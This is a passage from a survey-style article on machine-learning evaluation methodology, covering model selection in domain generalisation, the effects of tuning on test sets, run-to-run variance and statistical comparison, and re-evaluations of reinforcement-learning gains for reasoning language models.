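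*SWAD* (2021) comes close to this design. The SWAD method does not pick a single checkpoint. It averages the network's weights over every training step from the point where validation loss stops improving to the point where it has clearly risen, so it replaces the usual choice of checkpoint with a rule of its own. Its developers used it with both plain training and CORAL, and these are the average accuracies on five datasets:

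| Algorithm | One selected checkpoint | SWAD averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 63.3 | 66.9 |
| CORAL | 64.5 | 67.3 |

Averaging adds 3.6 points to plain training and 2.8 to CORAL, while switching from plain training to CORAL adds 1.2 points without averaging and 0.4 with it. On these datasets, whether the final model was averaged mattered more than which of the two algorithms trained it.

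The gains from averaging are somewhat inflated because the left-hand column comes from DomainBed, while the SWAD experiments used a smaller search space and trained for 15,000 steps on DomainNet instead of 5,000. In SWAD's rerun of plain training with the longer schedule, DomainNet accuracy rose from 40.9% to 44.0%, and the average over the five datasets was 64.2%. SWAD's average gain over that fairer baseline is 2.7 points, still much larger than any average gain in DomainBed's original comparison.

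A paper can report one result using a shared selection rule and another using the algorithm's own rule. The second result is fair only if the algorithm's rule uses no data from the test domain and the researchers fixed it before seeing any test scores.

### The search for a better rule

No rule that uses only the training data can be right for every test domain, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*. Suppose two checkpoints classify an image differently. There are two possible test domains in which every example is that image, one where the first checkpoint's answer is correct and one where the second's is. The training data are identical in both cases, so the rule cannot reliably pick the better checkpoint in both. The proof allows very artificial domains, so a rule may still work well for the differences between domains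 that occur in practice.

Liu and colleagues' rule keeps the checkpoints whose accuracy on the training domains is within half a percentage point of the best, then selects the one with the most reliable probabilities. Probabilities are reliable if, for instance, predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. In 360 runs on two datasets, the rule made probabilities on the test domain slightly more reliable. Accuracy rose by 0.21 points, but the 95% interval ran from −0.06 to 0.50, so there may be no gain. The accuracy limit was essential. When they chose checkpoints on Office-Home by a standard measure of reliability alone, they selected the network from before training began in 94% of runs, and accuracy on the test domain was 2.6%.

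Leave-one-domain-out looks like a better rehearsal for an unfamiliar domain than training-domain validation does, but it has not led to better choices so far. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, developed a rule that combines the two. It shortlists the 16 configurations out of 64 that do best in training-domain validation. It then picks the one with the highest leave-one-domain-out score, after subtracting a penalty for uneven results:

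score = mean accuracy − standard deviation across the left-out domains

Zaveri used test scores from two datasets to develop this rule, then fixed it before testing it on two others with 14 domains in total. The average change from ordinary training-domain validation was 0.10 points, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to 0.96. The new rule did better on five domains and worse on nine. All 14 chosen configurations had a higher score on the training domains than the ones they replaced, so the search worked as intended, but the score predicted performance on the test domain poorly.

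Zaveri suggests several possible reasons. The differences among the training domains may not resemble their differences from the test domain. Each trial model also trains on one fewer domain than the final model, so their best settings may differ. And a penalty for uneven results may mostly reflect noise. The experiments do not show which of these reasons apply.

A better selection rule may also add little. On Zaveri's two development datasets, training-domain validation chose configurations that scored on average 0.9 points below the best of the 64, compared with 2.1 points for plain leave-one-domain-out. But these were short training runs on one small network. In DomainBed, oracle selection raised the score of plain training by 5.5 points on TerraIncognita, a dataset of wildlife photographs from different camera locations, so a better rule could still help a lot on some data.

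### Stronger baselines and different starting points

After SWAD improved on plain training, later work improved plain training itself. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) tuned settings that DomainBed had left fixed, including the length of training and the pretrained weights the network starts from, and also averaged weights during training. Average accuracy over five datasets rose from 64.2% to 68.9%, above the best earlier result the paper lists, 68.1%.

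Part of that gain came from how Teterwak and colleagues used the validation images. The usual protocol sets aside 20% of the training domains to select a model and never trains on them. Teterwak and colleagues used these images to choose how long to train, then retrained on all the data, which added 1.2 points. A method that retrains has an advantage over one that does not, even if both are tuned on the same validation score.

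Other methods also added less to the stronger baseline. DiWA, which averages the weights of several separate runs, added 3.8 points to the older baseline but only 0.4 to ERM++. MIRO's gain fell from 1.7 points to 0.5. But ERM++ is hardly plain training. It averages weights much as SWAD does and starts from different pretrained weights, so its two-point lead over SWAD does not show that its training procedure is better.

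Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, questioned the use of starting weights trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. Most networks in these studies start with such weights, and some test domains consist of similar photographs. On Office-Home, training only the last layer gave 67.9% accuracy, while training the whole network gave 65.5%. Much of the score therefore came from ImageNet rather than from the training domains.

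Yu and colleagues reran ten algorithms, starting from weights learned without labels, and tested each trained model on two domains when the dataset had enough of them. SWAD still ranked first. Fishr, a newer method that had ranked third under the usual protocol, no longer beat plain training, and RSC rose from seventh to second. Many of the algorithms were within a point of each other, so small changes in rank mean little. But SWAD beat plain training by at least two points with both networks.

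They also found that oracle selection, which chooses the configuration by test accuracy, inflates results less when the configuration must suit several domains. On one group of domains, it added 1.26 points when the configuration had to suit one domain and 0.72 points when it had to suit three. A configuration is less likely to fit three test domains by chance than one.

### What "following DomainBed" means in 2025 and 2026

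Researchers still use DomainBed's protocol, but not always the same version. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) selects models by training-domain validation and describes 15,000 training steps on DomainNet as part of the DomainBed protocol. That number comes from the later change that raised plain training's score by three points, so scores from the two versions are not comparable, even when the papers reporting them all cite DomainBed.

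*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) selects models using only the training domains. It trains every configuration with three seeds, picks the one with the highest average validation accuracy, and reports that configuration's average test score across the seeds. DomainBed instead repeats the whole search three times. The newer design is closer to what a user would do, but its error bars omit the variation that would arise if a repeated search picked a different configuration. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising activities from sensor data, relies mainly on training-domain validation and adds oracle selection as a second protocol.

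*Moment Alignment* (2025) tries five configurations per algorithm instead of 20, and puts oracle results in its main text and training-domain results in an appendix. It argues that oracle selection is more realistic, because few people would deploy a model without checking it on at least a little data from where they will use it. This is reasonable for users who have such data, but their problem is no longer domain generalisation as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz defined it. A fair baseline for those users would be plain training that uses the labelled examples to fit the model as well as to choose its settings.

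The standard datasets may also be too easy for current models. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that CLIP, a large model trained on images and text, does well on them without further training, possibly because its training data included similar or identical images. If so, even with a perfectly fair selection rule, the comparison would partly measure how well each algorithm preserves what the model had already learned.

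## What happens when models are selected on the test set

Textbooks forbid test-tuning, or choosing hyperparameters by the reported test score. Many researchers do it anyway, partly because the organisers of some benchmarks, such as ImageNet and GLUE (a collection of language-understanding tasks), withhold the official test labels. Researchers then report scores on the public validation set, and some also tune on it. Fregonara and colleagues found this in the published code for several well-known image models and in the papers on the language models BERT and RoBERTa. Most metric-learning papers before 2020 also chose their models by test score.

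### How the highest score includes luck

A test score is a network's true accuracy plus an error that depends on which items happen to be in the test set. For a true accuracy p and n independent items, the typical size of this error, called the standard error, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At 90% accuracy on 1,000 items, this is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095, or 0.95 points.

Suppose a researcher trains 20 configurations that all have a true accuracy of 90%. Their test scores scatter around 90%, and chance determines which is highest. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The paper would then report about 91.8% instead of 90%.

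If the researcher instead chooses the network using 1,000 validation images, the winner's validation score is also about 91.8%. But its test score averages 90%, because luck on the validation images does not carry over to new ones. The chosen network is equally good either way, and its test score is misleading only if the test set was used to choose it.

Real configurations differ in quality, which reduces the inflation. A configuration that is five points better than the rest will be selected regardless of luck.

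### Why shared test items make the error smaller

The 1.8-point figure also assumes that chance affects each configuration's score independently, as if each had its own test set. In practice, all 20 classify the same images. If the test set contains many badly written digits, all the scores fall together and the order stays the same. The difference between two scores depends only on the images that exactly one of the two networks gets right.

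Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured how often this happens. They compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs and counted an agreement when both were right or both were wrong. On average, pairs agreed on 85% of images, whereas classifiers with the same accuracies but independent mistakes would have agreed on 62%. Disagreement was therefore 15% instead of 38%, which for equally accurate networks multiplies the inflation by √(0.15 / 0.38) ≈ 0.63. If the 20 configurations in the example were as alike as these classifiers, the winner would look about 1.1 points too good instead of 1.8.

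The example also makes the favourable assumption that the researcher fixes the 20 configurations in advance. Someone who sees each test score before deciding what to try next can overfit to the test set much more. Mania and colleagues describe the possible error on n test examples as around √(log k / n) for k models chosen in advance, and up to about √(k / n) for k models chosen adaptively. For 1,000 models and 50,000 test images, these are 1.2 and 14 percentage points, ignoring constants. They argue that errors on popular benchmarks have not been as large as the second figure partly because the models are similar to one another.

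### Nested cross-validation

When data are scarce, a single test set is small and its scores are noisy. Researchers therefore often use cross-validation, in which each of, say, ten parts of the data serves once as the test set. Cross-validating every configuration and reporting the highest average is test-tuning, because the examples that produce the reported score were also used to choose the configuration.

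Nested cross-validation avoids this by repeating the whole search in every round, using only the nine parts that are not the test set. Errica and colleagues' comparison of graph networks did this with a single validation split inside each round. A more thorough version tunes with a second cross-validation within the nine parts. With 20 configurations and five inner parts, this takes 10 × (20 × 5 + 1) = 1,010 training runs, including one per round to retrain the best configuration. Ordinary cross-validation takes 200.

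*On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) argues that choosing hyperparameters is a form of training and can overfit in the same way. To show this, Cawley and Talbot generated 1,000 datasets of 64 examples from a known source, so they could calculate each classifier's true error. As they adjusted the hyperparameters to lower the cross-validation error, the true error fell for 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, while the cross-validation error kept falling.

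They then measured how much a common shortcut distorts results on 13 real and artificial benchmarks. The shortcut was to choose two hyperparameters once, using all the data, and keep them fixed during cross-validation. Compared with choosing them again in every round (nested selection), it gave a lower error on all 13 datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 points and by 0.28 on average. The largest difference was on a breast-cancer dataset, where three competing classifiers were only 0.22 points apart under a sound protocol. An author who used the shortcut for one classifier and nested selection for the others could easily have reported the wrong classifier as the best.

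A biased selection protocol can favour some classifiers over others even when it is applied to all of them. Cawley and Talbot examined a popular protocol that tuned on the first five of up to 100 random splits of a dataset and used the median settings for every split, so some test examples had already influenced the settings. On five of the 13 datasets, this helped kernel ridge regression significantly more than it helped a Gaussian process classifier, and the reverse never happened. On a heart-disease dataset, it lowered their error rates by 1.01 and 0.27 percentage points, respectively. Reused test examples were only part of the cause. The protocol still gave lower errors in a simulation with entirely separate data, because the median of five searches is more reliable than the result of one.

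### Tuning 36,000 networks both ways

In October 2026, Fregonara and colleagues tested what happens when researchers tune every model on the test set. They used five benchmarks: CIFAR-10, a small artificial variant of MNIST called MNIST-1D, and three GLUE tasks. In the GLUE tasks, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), or whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

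They compared eight architectures on each benchmark and repeated the search 30 times for each architecture. Every repetition drew new training, validation and test sets and trained 30 random configurations, which makes 5 × 8 × 30 × 30 = 36,000 networks. From each group of 30, they picked one network by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy. Their gap measure is

Δ = A(λ_test, D_test) − A(λ_val, D_test)

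Here A is accuracy, D_test is the test set, and λ_test and λ_val are the configurations that scored highest on the test and validation sets. Suppose one configuration scores 94.0% on validation and 93.6% on test, while another scores 93.8% and 93.9%. Validation-tuning selects the first, for a reported accuracy of 93.6%. Test-tuning selects the second, for a reported accuracy of 93.9%, so Δ is 0.3 points. Δ can be zero but never negative, because λ_val is one of the same 30 networks from which λ_test was selected for its test accuracy.

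The validation and test sets came from the same source and were about the same size, so the two rules should pick equally good networks on average. The average gap is therefore also a good estimate of how far a test-tuned score exceeds the network's true accuracy.

| Benchmark | Test examples per run | Average gap across the eight models, in points | Models that rose when test-tuned alone | Models that rose when all were test-tuned |
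|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 0.72 to 1.56 | 3 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 1 | 0 |
| RTE | 509 | 1.26 to 2.81 | 5 | 0 |
| MRPC | 750 | 0.99 to 1.58 | 5 | 1 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 4 | 1 |

The gaps were largest on RTE, which had the smallest test sets, and smallest on CIFAR-10, which had the largest. For 30 equally good configurations with independent errors, the formula above implies an inflation of about 4.2 points on RTE and 0.47 on CIFAR-10, but the average gaps over the eight models were only 1.8 and 0.12. On CIFAR-10, the two rules picked the same configuration in almost half of the runs, so test-tuning often gained nothing.

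On 35 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark, the average gap was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. The gap is still a concern because test-tuning only ever raises scores. Averaging more runs reduces the effect of variation between runs, which raises scores about as often as it lowers them, but does not remove the effect of test-tuning.

### Test-tuning one model or all of them

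The last two columns of the table compare an unfair ranking with a fair one. The unfair ranking uses one model's test-tuned score and the other seven models' validation-tuned scores. Of the 40 models, 18 ranked higher when they had this advantage. On MNIST-1D, RTE and MRPC, it moved the second-best model into first place.

In the fair comparison, all eight models were tuned on the test set. Only two of the 40 scores overtook another model's, and the best model stayed the same on every benchmark. Both changes were swaps between models ranked next to each other. Their scores had differed by 0.30 and 0.14 points when the models were tuned on the validation set, much less than the variation between runs. Tuning on the test set raised all the scores on a benchmark by similar amounts, so it rarely changed their order.

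These rankings use averages over 30 runs, more than most studies can carry out. Within a single run, test-tuning every model reversed the order of 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 possible pairs on average, depending on the benchmark. Repeating the validation-tuned experiment with new data splits reversed 2.5 to 7.2 pairs. In a single-run comparison, the choice of split therefore affects the ranking more than test-tuning does, provided that every model is treated the same way.

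This proviso covers the number of configurations as well as the selection rule. In the earlier example with independent errors, the best of 20 configurations looks 1.8 points too good, and the best of five looks 1.1 points too good. An author who test-tunes a new method with 20 configurations and its baseline with five therefore gives the new method an undeserved lead of about 0.7 points.

Giving every model the same hyperparameter search may also explain why Fregonara and colleagues found a nearly even bias while Cawley and Talbot found an uneven one. Cawley and Talbot's classifiers used different procedures to choose their hyperparameters, some more prone to overfitting than others. In the 2026 study by Fregonara and colleagues, all the models on a benchmark had the same random search. Even so, the gaps on RTE differed by up to 1.55 points between models, so a lead smaller than that could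 be reversed.

### What this changes about the textbook rule

The rule against selecting models on the test set rests on two claims, that test-tuned scores are too high and that comparisons based on them are worthless. The experiment confirms the first and weakens the second. Test-tuned scores are still a poor guide to a model's accuracy on new data, and they cannot be compared directly with validation-tuned scores. But an old ranking of models that were all test-tuned with similar searches is probably still informative.

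When a researcher's strongest baseline has only a published, test-tuned score, the best solution is to retune the baseline on validation data. If that would take too much compute, Fregonara and colleagues suggest tuning the new method on the test set too and stating this openly. If a validation-tuned method still beats the test-tuned baseline, that is good evidence in its favour, because tuning on the test set gives the baseline an advantage. In new experiments where the researcher trains every model, there is little reason to tune on the test set, since a validation set only requires holding out some of the training data.

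Several features of the study limit how far its result extends:

- It used only random search, which ignores earlier results. Bayesian optimisation or a person who adjusts settings after each test score could exploit the test set more.
- The datasets were small, with at most 9,594 examples for the language tasks, and the largest language model had 142 million parameters. A small test set makes inflation worse, so larger tasks may show less of it, but nobody has checked this in the same way.
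- Most of the CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for a gain of 0.1 or 0.2 points to matter. Only one of them rose even in the unfair contest, so the stable ranking there says little about test-tuning.

The models also had different architectures, and on RTE the best scored more than 14 points above the worst. Papers often claim gains of a point or less over the best baseline. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that test-tuning preserves the ranking of clearly different models than that it preserves leads this small.

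### New test sets for old benchmarks

Test-tuning is milder in a single search than on a popular benchmark, where thousands of researchers see each other's test scores for years and build on whatever worked. To check for this effect, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They followed the original procedures for collecting and labelling images as closely as they could, then scored existing classifiers on the new sets.

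Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models' ranking hardly changed. Later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones. The best CIFAR-10 network fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and an early one fell from 88.5% to 77.5%. If years of tuning on the test set had caused the drop, later models should have lost more, because their designers had seen more test results.

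That contrast depends partly on the scale. The best network's error rate rose almost threefold, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the early network's about doubled. The preserved order is the more secure finding because it holds on either scale.

Recht and colleagues attributed most of the drop to slightly harder images. To test this, they made three versions of the new ImageNet set that differed in how consistently annotators had matched the images to their labels. Average accuracy ranged from 12 points below the original score to 2 points above it, although all three versions contained correctly labelled images from the same source.

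They acknowledged that their method could not detect test-tuning that had raised every model's score by about the same amount, the pattern Fregonara and colleagues later found. Fregonara's team also evaluated its own networks on the new CIFAR-10 images. Those chosen by validation accuracy scored 86.16% and those chosen by test accuracy scored 86.12%, so the advantage of test-tuning had disappeared.

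### Climbing the drug-property leaderboards

Leaderboards are at greater risk, because entrants tune separately and nobody ensures they follow the same rules. *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting* (Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 public leaderboards for predicting ADMET properties, which describe how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a drug, and whether the drug is toxic. The test data are public, so any entrant can tune on them.

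The team first tuned its own model properly and reached the top three on two of the 22 leaderboards. It then deliberately chose the model's input features and hyperparameters using the test data, and reached the top three on ten, including first place on five. The model rose from 16th to second at predicting whether a drug damages the liver, and from 14th to first at predicting one measure of how fast the liver breaks drugs down.

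This comparison was again unfair, because the rival models kept their published scores. The search was also more aggressive than the one in the 36,000-network study. It added groups of features one at a time based on earlier results, then used Bayesian optimisation. Tuning on the test set did not always help. On four leaderboards the test-tuned model scored slightly worse than the properly tuned version, and on the bioavailability leaderboard it stayed in 21st place.

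The audit also found that the code for two leading entries by one developer had, apparently by accident, divided the full dataset again before tuning, which put test molecules into the validation set. After Koleiev and colleagues corrected the split, one entry fell from first to third place and the other from second to eighth. Several of the auditors work for Receptor.AI, the company that made the model used in the experiment, so they have an interest in how rival entries look. But they released their code, so others can check the corrected split.

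Koleiev and colleagues recommend hidden test sets and ask entrants to submit working models instead of scores. Entrants could still learn about a hidden test set by submitting repeatedly. The Ladder, an algorithm that Recht and colleagues discuss, limits what entrants can learn from the test set. Researchers can also test on several partitions of the data instead of one fixed test set. *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET* (2026) compares eleven methods on the same 22 tasks using ten partitions of the molecules, so a method that was lucky on one partition would gain little from it.

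## Telling a real difference from random variation

Two methods can share a network, a search space, a tuning budget and a selection rule and still get different scores by chance. If each runs once, one will nearly always score higher, even if the two are identical. When scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.7 points. Two identical methods will then differ by more than 0.7 points about a third of the time, and many published gains are no larger than 0.7 points.

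### Where the variation comes from

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured how much each source of randomness changes scores on five tasks: classifying CIFAR-10 photographs, outlining objects in images, judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule.

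For each task they fixed the hyperparameters and varied one source of variation 200 times while holding the others constant. The sources included the initial weights, the order of the training examples and the sample of data. To vary the sample, they drew a training set at random with replacement and tested on examples left out of it. To measure the effect of the hyperparameter search, they fixed the other sources and ran 20 independent searches of 200 trials each. They did this for random search, Bayesian optimisation and a grid whose ranges they shifted slightly each time.

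The sample of data caused the most variance. The initial weights usually caused less than half as much, about the same as the order of the examples. The hyperparameter search caused about as much as the initial weights on average, although most papers run it only once. On the classification tasks, the standard-error formula √(p(1 − p)/n) closely matched the variation from the data sample, which suggests that small test sets were the main cause of that variation. The total variation was about as large as the typical improvement from one best published result to the next.

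### Why new seeds are not enough

A careful paper usually tunes a method once, retrains the chosen configuration with several seeds and averages the scores. All those runs share one data split and one tuned configuration. If the test set happens to suit the method, every run benefits, and averaging does not remove the advantage. For k runs, the variance of the average is

Var = V/k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρV

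Here V is the variance of a single score and ρ is the average correlation that the shared choices create between runs. More runs shrink the first term, but the second approaches ρV. If ρ is 0.5, ten runs leave a variance of 0.55V and a thousand runs leave about 0.5V, the same as two fully independent runs. The ten scores also vary less than independent scores would, so a standard error computed from their spread is about 3.3 times too small.

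In the experiments by Bouthillier and colleagues, changing only the initial weights worked about as badly as in this example. Even on the most favourable task, 100 such runs were only about as informative as two independent ones. Full independence requires repeating the whole search on a new split every time. Doing that 100 times took 1,070 hours, while tuning once and retraining 100 times took 21 hours. A compromise is to tune once but vary everything else, including the split. This takes no more computing time than changing only the initial weights, and 100 of these runs were as informative as between two and about 100 independent ones, depending on the task.

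An earlier example of a misleading split comes from research on graph networks. *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation* (Shchur, Mumme and colleagues, 2018) compared networks that classify items in a graph, such as papers linked by citations. Previous studies had all used the same split of the same three datasets. Shchur and colleagues gave every network the same training procedure and hyperparameter search, then tested the networks on that split, on another random split of the same size and, in their main experiment, on 100 random splits with 20 initialisations each. The table shows accuracy in per cent for three of the networks.

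| Dataset | Split | GCN | GAT | MoNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Standard | 81.9 | 82.8 | 82.2 |
| Cora | Another | 79.0 | 77.9 | 77.9 |
| Cora | Average of 100 | 81.5 | 81.8 | 81.3 |
| PubMed | Standard | 79.0 | 77.0 | 77.7 |
| PubMed | Another | 69.5 | 69.5 | 70.7 |
| PubMed | Average of 100 | 77.8 | 78.7 | 78.6 |

On Cora, GAT leads GCN by 0.9 points on the standard split and trails it by 1.1 on the other. If each single-split score averages 20 initialisations, as in the main experiment, Welch's t-test gives t ≈ 4.3 for the first gap and t ≈ 5.0 for the second, so both are highly significant. Each is probably a real difference on its own split, but neither shows which network will do better on new data. More seeds on either split would not have exposed this problem. Over 100 splits, the three networks are within half a point of each other on Cora.

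Many repetitions can also reveal rare failures. On a dataset of photographic products sold by Amazon, GAT's median accuracy was close to the other networks', but 138 of its 2,000 runs scored below 40%. Five runs would have missed these failures about 70% of the time. The failures lowered GAT's average to 85.7%, compared with 91.2% for GCN. Whether the average is a fairer summary than the median depends on whether a user would notice and repeat a failed run. The settings may also partly explain the failures, because Shchur and colleagues chose them on Cora and one other citation dataset and reused them for all the datasets.

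### The probability that one method beats another

Bouthillier and colleagues suggest asking how often method A would beat method B if a researcher repeated the comparison. The estimate is the share of paired runs that A wins:

P(A > B) = (1/k) Σ I[aᵢ > bᵢ]

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two methods' scores on split i, and I is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose the digits researcher tests the shortcut network and the plain one on ten random splits (the scores are invented):

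| Split | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.9 | 98.5 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| Plain network | 98.3 | 98.5 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 98.1 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 98.4 |

The shortcut network wins on every split except the second and the eighth, so the estimate is 8/10 = 0.8. To find its uncertainty, the researcher draws ten pairs from the table at random with replacement, computes the share of wins, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results run from 0.5 to 1.0.

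Bouthillier and colleagues set two conditions for declaring A better. The lower end of the interval must be above 0.5, which makes the result significant, and the upper end must be above a threshold for a meaningful difference, which they set at 0.75. The result in the table narrowly fails the first condition. With 16 wins in 20 splits, the interval would be 0.60 to 0.95 and the result would meet both conditions.

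This measure ignores the size of each win. A paired t-test uses the sizes and gives t ≈ 2.9 for the same table. That is above the 5% threshold of about 2.3, so the difference is significant by this test. Both calculations somewhat overstate the strength of the evidence, because the ten splits reuse the same 70,000 images.

The threshold of 0.75 is demanding. If the scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, A must lead by about 0.95σ on average to win three times in four. That standard is sensible for someone who will train one model and use it, but too strict for a researcher who wants to collect small, dependable gains.

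Bouthillier and colleagues simulated comparisons to measure how often each decision rule errs. Judging by one run of each method produced a false winner about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. Using the probability of outperforming, estimated from 50 runs, reduced these rates to about 5% and 30%. Comparing 50-run averages missed about 90% of meaningful improvements, mainly because the rule required a fixed lead of two standard deviations, chosen to match typical published gains. A t-test would have missed fewer because the lead it requires shrinks as runs accumulate.

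### A test with thirty questions

Random variation is especially troublesome in research on reasoning language models, which write out their working before they answer. A popular test, AIME 2024, has 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition, so each answer is worth 3.3 percentage points. The same trained model can also score differently on each run.

The reason is that a language model draws each token at random. It computes a number zᵢ for every possible next token and picks token i with probability

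pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature. At low T, the model almost always picks the most likely token, and its choices vary more as T rises. A second setting, top-p, restricts the draw to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, using 20 seeds for each. Scores for the same model varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and up to 13 on AMC 2023, which has 40 questions. They recommend averaging at least ten evaluations on tests this small. Published papers had used anywhere from one to 64 evaluations.

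They then changed the evaluation settings one at a time:

- Moving the temperature between 0 and 1 changed a model's average score by up to 15 points, and changing top-p moved it by up to 8.
- Running the same evaluation on five computing clusters changed the AIME score of one model by up to 8 points and another by 6. Chance alone would spread five ten-run averages by something like four points, so the hardware probably had a real effect, but a smaller one than these figures suggest.
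- Models trained to follow instructions did worse without the message format they were trained on. Some base models, which have had no such training, may do better without it.
- A low limit on the length of the answer cut off the working and lowered accuracy.

Two evaluation programs gave the same score to one model but scored the other model at 22.2% and 17.7%. Each score is an average over only three seeds, so this 4.5-point difference may be due to chance.

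### Which training gains survived

Hochlehnert and colleagues next re-evaluated published models under one set-up, with the temperature and top-p tuned for each model. Some of the models had been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and others with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions. The table shows a 1.5-billion-parameter starting model, R1-Distill, and four models made from it by reinforcement learning. Each score is the average of ten evaluations, followed by their standard deviation.

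| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill (start) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but these disappeared. Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that only DeepScaleR had improved robustly.

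That verdict is a little harsh on the others. One of the paper's charts compares the gains with the spread of the starting model's single evaluations, but an average of ten evaluations is √10 times as precise as one. STILL-3's gain of 6.0 points on AIME 2024 is significant on its own by Welch's test (t ≈ 2.6). The better argument against STILL-3 is that its gain shrinks to 1.7 points on the 2025 problems. Ten evaluations give a fairly precise average for 30 particular questions, but new questions are needed to test whether the improvement carries over. DeepScaleR's gain is about 8 points in both years.

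Smaller gains take many more evaluations to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of Δ points at the 5% level, a researcher needs about 16σ²/Δ² evaluations of each model. With σ = 5, close to the figure for R1-Distill, that is 16 evaluations for a five-point gain and 100 for a two-point gain.

Reinforcement learning helped more when it started from models without previous instruction training. For example, the Oat-Zero method raised a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model of this kind from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH500, a set of 500 problems. The developers' own instruction-trained version of that model scored 82.9%. Another method, LIMR, raised the same starting model's score by ten points on AIME 2024 but not at all on AIME 2025.

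Gains from supervised fine-tuning held up best. OpenThinker, for example, scored 30.5% and 26.0% on the two AIME tests, against 12.3% and 7.3% for the model it started from. Hochlehnert and colleagues took this as a sign that supervised fine-tuning is the more mature technique. The comparison is uneven, though, because OpenThinker learned from solutions written by a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and part of its gain comes from that model.

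A second re-evaluation found that some published scores were too high and others too low. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 published scores with averages of 32 evaluations under a standard set-up. Open-RS3 fell from 46.7% to 30.9% on AIME 2024, close to the 29.7% in the table above, and STILL-3 fell from 39.3% to 31.5%, but six of the 14 scores rose. The largest errors inflated the published scores, but the overall pattern looks more like inconsistent measurement than systematic exaggeration.

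### Baselines that a better prompt would raise

A claimed gain from training depends on the untrained model's score as well as the trained model's. In a 2025 post, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the untrained models' scores in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning. They compared each score with the developers' official figure or the one from *A Sober Look*, which Prabhu had co-written. Most of the papers had reported much lower baselines than these reference figures. In several cases, even the trained model scored below the reference figure for the untrained one.

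The likely causes were ordinary evaluation choices: the prompt, the temperature, the limit on answer length and the program that extracts the final answer. If an untrained model solves a problem but writes the answer in the wrong format, it gets no credit. Training can fix the format, but so can a better prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. Prompts and sampling settings are therefore hyperparameters, and a baseline run with a poor prompt has not been tuned.

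One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, had surprised many researchers by reporting that even random rewards improved a model's mathematics. It put the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at about 49% on MATH500, where the standardised figure is 64.3%. The change in baseline makes a large difference to the gains:

| Reward | Reported gain | Gain measured from 64.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 13.5 |
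| Random | 21.4 | 6.1 |
| Correct format only | 16.4 | 1.1 |

The last column mixes two evaluation set-ups, so it has the same weakness as an audit that retunes only the baseline. The set-up that raised the untrained model's score by 15 points might have raised the trained models' scores too. Chandak and colleagues could not check this because the trained models were not publicly available, so the reported gains are unproven but not refuted.

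Later studies have limited the scope of the surprising claims without discrediting reinforcement learning. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined several of these claims in *Mirage or Method?*, including the claim that training on one example can match training on a whole dataset. They traced the conflicting conclusions to how well a model already suited the task. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) trained models on logic problems using rewards for correct answers, random rewards or format-only rewards, with the same training budget for each. Only rewards for correct answers reproduced the gains on other tasks.

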